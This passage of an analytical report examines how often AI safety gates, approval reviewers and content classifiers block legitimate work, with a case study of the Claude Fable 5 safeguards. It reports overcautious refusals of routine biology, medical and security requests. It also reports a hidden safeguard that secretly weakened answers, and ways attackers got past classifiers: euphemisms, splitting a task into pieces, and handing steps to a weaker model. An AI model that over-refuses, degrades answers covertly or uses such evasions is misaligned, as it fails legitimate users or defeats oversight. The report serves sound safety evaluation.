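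The misses help explain why Anthropic could not lower both rates. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a weak sign of consent as enough. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. Requiring more explicit consent will stop more of these actions, but it will also block more users who had already said what they wanted.

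The rules have changed considerably since March, and Anthropic's later documentation lists dozens of additions. One blocks the forced deletion of a folder if the folder's name came only from the output of an earlier command, which the classifier never receives. The agent can get past this block by writing out the exact path. Other changes loosened the rules, which used to block all direct pushes to a repository's main branch and now generally allow them.

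Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these changes whether the false-block rate has risen or fallen. Anthropic's August announcement reports several new results about misses but no new false-block rate. According to its *Choose a permission mode*, as of December 2026, auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. The 0.4% rate comes from employees' use under an older set of rules, and a far wider group now uses the gate.

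### What a user's approval is worth

Trębacz and colleagues measured the Codex reviewer against actions that users had approved. On OpenAI's internal traffic from March 2026, the reviewer accepted 99.1% of the requests to act outside the sandbox. By that standard, the false-block rate was 0.9% of reviewed actions.

In the illustrative snapshot, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 reviewed requests, which is 240 times as often. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that Codex stops for approval roughly 200 times less often.

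But many approvals are careless. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its requests to act. A gap that large suggests that users read plans more closely, though plans may also deserve more objections. In the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only about one in seven stopped a planted dangerous command.

Careless approvals distort the measure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and users approve 9 of those along with all 990 acceptable ones. A perfect reviewer would accept 990 of the 999 approved actions, or 99.1%, the same as OpenAI's result. A reviewer that accepted everything would score 100%. The measure counts every harmful action that the user approved and the reviewer caught as a false block, so an operator who tried to maximise the score would end up with a reviewer that blocks nothing.

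User approval still gives an upper limit for the actions that users approved. At most 0.9% of them were false blocks, and the true share may be much lower. It also measures how often the reviewer blocks actions users would have taken anyway, which affects whether they keep it switched on. It doesn't measure false blocks among the actions that users refused, some of which were probably acceptable.

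OpenAI tests separately for misses to check that the reviewer isn't too lenient. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used hostile text to try to make the agent run code, reveal secrets or upload data. The first figure implies a miss rate of 9.7% on oversteps, compared with 17% for auto mode. These rates don't show which gate is better, because OpenAI wrote its cases for the test, while Anthropic took its cases from real sessions.

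### Two generations of a content gate

Anthropic has also measured content gates that it designed to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the reply as the model writes it, and can stop it at any point. The first version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It was very hard to break, but it refused too many requests to be sold as a product.

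Three changes reduced the refusal rate: many more examples of permitted content in the rules, recalibrated thresholds and more varied training data. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic under weapons rules like those of the prototype. Under narrower rules covering only chemical weapons, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues got the last figure by comparing refusals with and without the gate on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. The comparison leaves out refusals that the main model would have made anyway, so it measures what the gate adds. The increase of 0.38 points is only 19 conversations, and treating them as a simple count gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

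The low rate was partly a design choice. Sharma and colleagues looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false blocks under fixed limits. One limit allowed an increase of at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Any gate can meet such a limit if its threshold is high enough, so the more important result is how many attacks it still caught. At that setting, the guarded system refused 95% of attempts to trick it with methods it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone.

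*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this design with one that evaluates each reply together with its prompt. Attackers had evaded the older system by, for example, having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the reply. The new system also has two stages. The first uses the main model's internal activity to screen all traffic, which takes very little compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and blocking then depends on both scores combined.

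Cunningham and colleagues ran this gate silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different traffic, main models and rules. The new gate would have refused about a third fewer queries than their own version of the older design, which had a rate of 0.073%. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates (0.038% and 0.036%) but needed far more computing power.

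The new gate also seems harder to break. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four, but the difference could be due to luck.

The assumption that all traffic is benign is hard to defend when a gate blocks so few queries. If 2 queries in 10,000 were real attempts to get weapons information, and the gate caught them, 40% of its blocks would be correct.

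An average over all traffic also hides how unevenly the blocks fall. Sharma and colleagues noticed a larger increase in false blocks on questions about chemistry. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology, and all the new gate's blocks fell on those, it would block 5% of them, a hundred times the published rate.

### Per action, per query, per session

Some companies report how many sessions or chats contain a block. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, relays an analysis by Gusto, which makes software for small businesses. About 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial by auto mode. At Cursor, the gate blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. The published figures have very different denominators:

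| Gate | Published figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic employees | 0.4% blocked | Agent actions |
| Auto mode, Gusto | About 10% with a denial | Sessions |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | 0.9% denied | Actions outside the sandbox |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | 0.07% denied | All agent actions |
| Cursor's Auto-review | About 4% blocked | Reviewed actions |
| Cursor's Auto-review | About 7% interrupted | Chats |
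| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | 0.38 points more refusals | Conversations |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | 0.05% refused | Queries |

A small rate per action can become a large one per session. If each acceptable action has the same independent chance f of a false block, the chance of at least one in a session of n reviewed actions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.4% and n = 200, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. A developer who leaves an agent working for hours can therefore expect false blocks routinely, even if the gate is right about 99.6% of acceptable actions. Over the interval for f, the chance ranges from 45% at 0.3% to 63% at 0.5%.

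By the same formula, at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. If Gusto's sessions were about that long, its 10% figure could come entirely from false blocks. This casts doubt on Vorwerck's use of the figure as evidence that the classifier is effective without slowing legitimate tasks.

This doesn't show that Gusto's blocks were false. One of its engineers told Vorwerck that when auto mode blocked him, the block was justified and came with an explanation. A few such cases can't establish what share of the blocks were false, and the 10% figure is consistent with nearly all of them being right or nearly all being wrong. Gusto could estimate that share by drawing 50 blocks at random and having someone who knows the work judge each one.

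Cursor's two figures are consistent only if most chats contain very few reviewed actions or the agent usually recovers without help. At 4% per action, a chat with two reviewed actions would have an 8% chance of a block, and a chat with 20 would have a 56% chance. Gomes and McPeak say that both explanations apply, because allowlists and sandboxing handle most actions before they reach the gate and many blocks never lead to an interruption.

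The formula also assumes that false blocks are independent, which is too simple. Agents often retry a blocked action in a slightly different form, and the retry may be blocked for the same reason. Claude Code also reuses some denials, so if the classifier refuses a connection to a server, that denial normally stands until the user's next turn. False blocks therefore come in clusters, which affect fewer sessions but each more severely. If they always came in pairs, the chance of at least one in 200 actions would be 33% instead of 55%, and it would take about 53 actions rather than 26 to reach Gusto's 10%.

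Clustering also determines how often auto mode hands control back to the user, which it does after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If false blocks were independent, the chance that any three acceptable actions in a row would all be blocked would be one in 16 million, and 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions. When developers regularly hit the limit of three on ordinary work, the same misunderstanding is probably causing the repeated blocks. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure, which the user can fix.

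### When the agent can try another way

The harm from a false block depends on what the agent does next. Auto mode instructs a blocked agent to look for a safer path and not to evade the block. Anthropic says this makes false positives "survivable", since a long task would rarely finish if every false block ended the session.

We can roughly estimate how much retrying reduces the burden of a block by counting a retry as 1 unit and an interruption as 20. If every block interrupted the user, the average burden would be 20 units. If the agent always retries first and succeeds four times in seven, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the average is 1 + 20 × 3/7, or about 9.6. With a 90% success rate, it would be 3.

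OpenAI reports that Codex recovers after more than half of denials, but this figure combines correct and false denials, which may have different recovery rates. An agent correctly stopped from deleting every branch can delete only its own branches instead. When a denial is false, the blocked action was already acceptable, and there may be no safer version to try. For example, if a user asks for code to go to the company's second repository and the gate doesn't treat that repository as trusted, the agent can only ask or give up, unless it finds a slower or clumsier route. Taking that route would be logged as a recovery even though the user got a worse result.

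The agent also needs the reason for a block. Cursor's gate sends an explanation, as Anthropic's did when auto mode launched. According to Anthropic's later documentation, however, in most sessions the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". This text doesn't show whether the problem was the destination, the scope of the command or a missing permission, and if the agent corrects the wrong one, the gate blocks it again.

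Mistaken blocks are hardest to recover from when no user is there to ask. Auto mode originally ended an unattended run after repeated blocks. The later version continues without the blocked action, so an overnight job may finish with a step missing. Reusing denials makes this worse, because a refused connection can stay refused until the unattended run ends. One mistaken block on a software package server could stop every later download from it.

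Retries let through more harmful actions as well as more acceptable ones. If an agent keeps trying a harmful action and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts will succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a gate sometimes gives different decisions on the same case. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that their gate allowed only six times out of ten, and treated them as a sign that the policy was unclear. An operator who allows retries to make false blocks less disruptive should therefore measure misses over the whole session, including every attempt after the first block.

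## A case report: the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic changed the content gates on Claude Fable 5 four times in the three months after launch. It has left an unusually full record of why it accepted false blocks and what persuaded it to reduce them, which published block rates do not show. Most of the record comes from Anthropic, so it is better evidence of what the company did and the reasons it gave than of how well the changes worked.

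| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect on blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with broad gates | Many false blocks, by design |
| 10 June | Anthropic agrees to make a hidden safeguard visible | More false blocks for a time |
| 1 July | Return after a suspension, with a new cybersecurity classifier | More false blocks in routine coding |
| 7 August | Narrower biology rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
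| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with narrower cybersecurity rules | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, with wider access for verified organisations | No figure |

### Whom the launch gates stopped

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The difference was Fable 5's safeguards, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a safeguard was triggered in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In biology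 and chemistry it made little attempt to be selective, and most requests fell back to Opus 4.8.

The 5% figure includes correct blocks and averages over many people who never ask about biology or security. Outside evaluators triggered the safeguards more often because their tests contain more science than ordinary traffic. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. The figure was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

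For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous user took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, and put each question separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The gate on Fable 5 blocked 43: all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

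The method was mechanical and easy to repeat, but the headline rate of 36% depends entirely on which subjects the tester chose. The tester also emphasized that the gate blocked school biology more often than virology. That difference rests on four questions, and if the true rates were equal, a gap at least as large would appear about one time in ten. The near-total block on school biology is more credible because it is consistent with Vals AI's result. Anthropic also intended that block at the time, so it isn't evidence that the classifier was malfunctioning.

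Individual reports are consistent with this. For *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a Business Insider reporter asked Fable 5 simple questions about cancer, such as how misinformation about it spreads, and Opus 4.8 took over. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the gate had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

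After the model's return in July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity gate was meant to block, which helps to sort these complaints. The list has four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, evading defences | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can check who is asking |
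| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow, though the margin catches some |

By this standard, the gate was wrong to stop Lee's incident-response work. If it stopped a penetration tester from writing an exploit, the tester could dispute only the policy, because Anthropic chose to block such work even though it accepts that this is a normal part of a security professional's job.

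### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one more restriction, on requests about developing frontier language models, such as help with building the systems that train them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage about it from the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. The safeguard would make Fable 5 itself less effective, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity, instead of handing the request to another model, and would not tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to roughly 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because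 AI developers are likely to be heavy users.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called it "secret sabotage". A user who gets a deliberately weakened answer can't tell whether the model is bad at the task or has been limited, and so has no reason to reword the request, try another model or complain.

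Anthropic backed down within about a day. It apologised and said that flagged requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly and produce "very few false positives".

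The trade-off is plausible, because an attacker who sees every block can find the boundary by trial and error, and a developer may respond by blocking more of the requests near it. But only Anthropic could have checked the claim of very few false positives, because the people affected would not have known. An operator who wants to reduce false blocks over time is probably better off with more errors that users can see than with fewer that nobody can report. Making the restriction visible does not settle whether it is right, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it altogether.

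### Why the July gate flagged more code

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the safeguards and prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

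Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

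Weighing the harm from misses against the harm from over-blocking would normally have favoured leaving the safeguard unchanged, because the same help was so easy to get elsewhere. But a miss could now also lead to another suspension of the model for all its users, a risk that had little to do with cyberattacks. That risk may explain the decision better than the danger of the technique does, though Anthropic does not say so. Anthropic does present a wide margin as a buffer against people who get only slightly past the safeguard, and a known way into the margin makes that buffer less useful.

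paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that many people thought Claude Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned. An outside benchmark test then showed that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### What the blocks cost

How much a blocked user lost depended heavily on the fallback. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined score was 93.2%, the second highest of any model. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.6%, in 94th place. On about 38% of the questions, therefore, the gate stopped Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. A student asking such questions in Anthropic's app would have lost little, but a company using the API without enabling the fallback would have received no answer.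 On Vals AI's overall index, the two scoring methods differed by only 0.2 points, which again shows how concentrated the blocks were.

The fallback worked less well for long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with 17.6% of those where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. Some of the gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder, since the safeguards, rather than the evaluators, determined which tasks were diverted.

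Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same model with different safeguards. According to paddo, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored about five points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and in a footnote attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that were triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A false block doesn't affect the score if the agent still finishes the task, so the safeguards probably interrupted more than 5% of tasks.

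Anthropic also lost some goodwill because of the blocks. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. There is little evidence of more serious harm. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would fail people using AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease, but the posts that Goldman quotes describe no particular project that stalled. Lee's account describes a defender who got a weaker assistant, but no attack that succeeded as a result.

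### Was the wide margin justified?

Anthropic's best argument is that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model by "weeks or months". That roughly fits the dates, since the narrower biology gate arrived 59 days after launch. Allowing for the suspension, people could use Fable 5 on about 40 of those days. If Anthropic had waited, programmers, lawyers and analysts would have gone without it for the whole period. Biologists still had what they had before. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, points out that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms, so nobody had to use Fable 5 or accept its conditions.

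The possible harm was also severe. Anthropic's tests indicated that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere. If an operator cannot yet tell a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon, it has good reason to refuse both temporarily.

Critics can reply that this argument justifies only a temporary margin. The August update still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so drug developers faced a delay with no end date. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic let itself use its top model for frontier AI research while limiting everyone else. Even Andrej Karpathy, a new Anthropic employee, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

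People blocked by the gates also had few ways to contest a decision. Anthropic invited comments on the cybersecurity rules by email and asked users to keep sending feedback. It did much more for people who found ways past the safeguards. It set up a reporting programme on HackerOne (a platform through which companies collect security reports), drafted a scale for grading severity and planned for a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. In its posts from June to August, Anthropic described no procedure for reviewing a particular false block and did not disclose how many complaints arrived, how many it upheld or whether any became training labels.

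On balance, Anthropic's argument is strong for the biology gate in its first weeks. It is weak for the July coding gate, because freely available models could already do what that gate guarded against. The critics' complaint about appeals holds in both cases, because Anthropic could have offered to review individual blocks however wide it made the margin.

Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most powerful models for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives. It promised not to train new Claude models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. That promise leaves open whether Anthropic could use the data to train the safeguards. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because the retention requirement would have meant handing over its private questions.

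### How Anthropic narrowed the biology gate

Biology requests are hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones, because researchers often need dangerous things to make useful ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A rule against questions about isolating toxins would have stopped them, while a rule allowing any question with a medical purpose would be easy to exploit.

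Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from experts, to describe permitted uses in detail. It then retrained the classifier on data made from the new rules. Anthropic checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, and that it would let through more harmless requests, such as questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork.

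People therefore influenced the gate mainly through its rules. Experts helped decide what it should allow, and Anthropic does not describe anyone correcting its decisions on individual blocked requests. The update is reasonable evidence that a clearer policy can reduce blocks, but it doesn't test whether retraining a gate on users' complaints improves it.

Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving to leave a smaller safety margin, and the caption adds that the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. A smaller margin alone would probably let more harm through, but better discrimination would not necessarily do so. Readers would need miss rates from before and after the update to tell how much of the improvement came from each change, but Anthropic gives only the word "generally".

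Each remaining false block also did less harm to users, because by August, biology requests that triggered the gate went to Claude Opus 5, a newer and more capable model than the Opus 4.8 that had answered them in June.

### What the 85% and 60% figures measure

The 85% reduction is a change in the number of biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's testing. Suppose the old gate caused 1,000 fallbacks, 960 on harmless requests and 40 on dangerous ones, and the new gate causes 150. If it still catches all 40 dangerous requests, false blocks have fallen from 960 to 110. If it catches only 20, false blocks have fallen to 130 and there are 20 new misses. Anthropic could report an 85% reduction in either case. (The counts are invented.)

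We also can't tell from the 85% figure how many harmless requests the gate still blocks. If it blocked 95% of harmless biology questions in June, a guess based on the phrase "almost all", then an 85% cut would leave about 14% blocked. That would be a great relief to students and patients, but the rate would still be far above those Anthropic reports for its content gates over general traffic. Rates would also vary widely around that average, because the gate would now usually let through a question about a blood test but not one about designing a protein.

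The same number appeared in September, when Axios reported that Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions. This was almost certainly the August improvement restated, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the new model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Treating the two announcements as separate gains would give a total reduction of about 98%.

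The 60% figure for cybersecurity, which Axios attributes to Anthropic, applies to "some users" and counts interventions per session. Part of the 60% came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps people defending their own software, but still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to work. This rule is probably easier for a gate to apply than the previous one. Anthropic had aimed to block searches for flaws that other models could not find, but a request seldom shows how hard a flaw will be to find.

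Suppose that 100 interventions on Fable 5 consisted of 45 searches for flaws in source code, 45 harmless defensive tasks and 10 attacks. If the new policy allows all the searches and the improved classifier allows 15 of the defensive tasks, interventions fall by 60%, but false blocks of defensive work fall by only a third. Some of the reduction may also reverse the tightening in July. When the security firm Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker, the model identified known flaws and sometimes wrote inputs demonstrating them. The September policy permits both, though much the same behaviour preceded the suspension in June.

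The system card has better evidence that false blocks fell. Anthropic took a sample of cybersecurity traffic to two earlier models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and compared how often different gates would block them. Fable 5.1's gate blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. Because every gate was tested on the same sessions, differences in users' behaviour cannot explain the result. The result still depends on the language model's labels, and it cannot show whether the classifier became more accurate or only more lenient.

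The miss rate matters again here, and Anthropic published more about it than it did for biology. The gate on Fable 5.1 scored near the maximum on a test made up of harmful requests. That is reassuring, but a test the gate passes almost perfectly can't detect a small deterioration on harder cases. In a tougher internal test, an automated attacker had 400 calls to the guarded model, learned after each one whether the gate had blocked it, and could then try another approach. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test.

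Outside testers found few weaknesses. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits, and never got a complete working one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it got one by splitting the task into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Together, these tests make a large rise in cybersecurity misses unlikely, but they don't provide a miss rate on real traffic to compare with the 60%.

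Anthropic's account of how it trained the cybersecurity classifier describes the harmful examples but not the harmless ones. Anthropic started with harmful exchanges, added variations that resembled likely attacks, and then repeatedly added new attacks from automated testers. The omission may matter for false blocks, because harmless examples would teach the classifier not to block debugging.

### Finding out who is asking

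Some false blocks will remain however good the classifier becomes, because the same request can be legitimate from one person and criminal from another. Anthropic makes this point about penetration testing, whose legitimacy depends on who is doing it and whether they have authorisation. A request for help with an exploit may not include either of these facts.

Verified access supplies some of the missing information. Suppose that 2% of all the people who ask for a certain kind of exploit are malicious, but only 0.02% of those whose employer and purpose Anthropic has checked. With a threshold of 0.1%, the gate should block the request from a stranger and allow it from a verified user. The operator avoids false blocks of verified users without lowering its guard against anyone else. (These percentages are invented.)

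Anthropic has moved gradually in this direction. At launch, it gave Mythos 5 to existing partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software, and promised access to a small number of biology researchers. By September, its Life Sciences Verification Program offered vetted people Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, but the equivalent cybersecurity programme did not yet include that model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Anthropic had recently expanded both programmes and that organisations in either field could apply for Mythos. Fable 5.2 kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

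Verification shifts some of the burden onto applicants, who have to wait and prove who they are. This was what angered the engineer whose security work Claude Code interrupted. A hospital or a large security firm can assign someone to the paperwork, but a student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a researcher without an institution may find it harder to show that their work is legitimate, even though their requests may be just as harmless. Verification also shows more about who someone is than about what they will do next, and a criminal who steals a verified account faces weaker safeguards than before.

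The programmes will also make Fable's false blocks harder to track. As biologists and security professionals move to Mythos, they will take many of the harmless requests that Fable's gate was most likely to block. Fable's false-block rate will then fall even if the gate treats each request the same way. To find out whether legitimate users are better off, Anthropic would have to track the same kinds of work across both models and include the applicants it turned down.

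## Experiments on human reviewers: how good are the labels?

Users who approve an agent's actions, annotators who check audit samples and experts who hear appeals all make mistakes. An operator cannot count these mistakes from a log, which contains only the reviewers' verdicts. Researchers can measure how often reviewers are wrong by running experiments in which the right answers are known in advance.

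### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic ran such an experiment before it made auto mode the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. They worked in an environment built for the study and approved or refused an agent's requests. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, since only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands:

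| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands (95% interval 12–16%), while auto mode stopped 89%. Adding a human check behind auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

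Testers also did worse later in their sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of these commands at random. If it didn't, some of the decline may be because people who approve quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

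The setting probably made people look like worse reviewers than they are. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and approving a risky command in a disposable environment is not unreasonable. A developer guarding a production database would presumably read more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement the study was meant to justify. The company decided which commands counted as dangerous and didn't list them in the announcement. Willison agreed that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

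Anthropic reports no false-block rate on ordinary commands for either the testers or auto mode, which is the largest gap. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore compares only miss rates (86% for people, 11% for auto mode) and cannot show which would interrupt legitimate work more often.

Human reviewers look better in an experiment that measured both missed overreach and false blocks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, a false-block rate of 5.9%.

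These reviewers had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. There were only 18 prompts, more than a third of them deserved a refusal, and each described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. The overreach was also milder, and people disagreed about whether some of it was overreach. For example, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Human approval evidently has some value, but it can lose nearly all of it when prompts are numerous, technical and almost always harmless.

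Anthropic had conceded something similar in March, writing that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. How much this matters depends on how many users do so.

### What an approval records

The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is, by itself, little evidence that people approve commands without reading them, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The planted commands show how often people approve without reading. The much higher rejection rate for plans (39%) also suggests that people approve some commands without reading them.

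Many users have stopped answering the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands. Some of these rules are narrow, but 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An approval from a rule does not reflect a judgement about the action. The prompts that people still answer are also a biased sample, because they come from users who have not opted out and concern commands that no rule covers.

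*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traced 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not contain enough information to judge the action, for example because it named a script without showing the code inside.

Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against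 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact shares may not hold for developers in general.

Refusals are also ambiguous. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers stepped in while an agent was working, 65% mentioned that it had misunderstood the task and 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. If people refuse permission prompts for a similar mix of reasons, most refusals are responses to misunderstandings or poor approaches rather than to danger. An operator who treats every refusal as a harmful example would then train the gate to block clumsy but harmless work.

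The same person may even label the same action differently at different times. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants whether the assistant should take certain actions automatically, only after asking, or never. Some participants later set rules that sent such actions to them for approval. When prompted about 56 overreaching actions that they had said the assistant should never take, they approved 24.

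### A thousand labelled prompts

A short calculation shows what such labels are worth. Take 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. Assume that reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, and reject 3% of the rest, which is roughly the rate at which Claude Code users reject prompts of every kind. The expected numbers are:

| | Labelled acceptable | Labelled dangerous | Total |
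|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions | 960.3 | 29.7 | 990 |
| Dangerous actions | 8.6 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Total | 968.9 | 31.1 | 1,000 |

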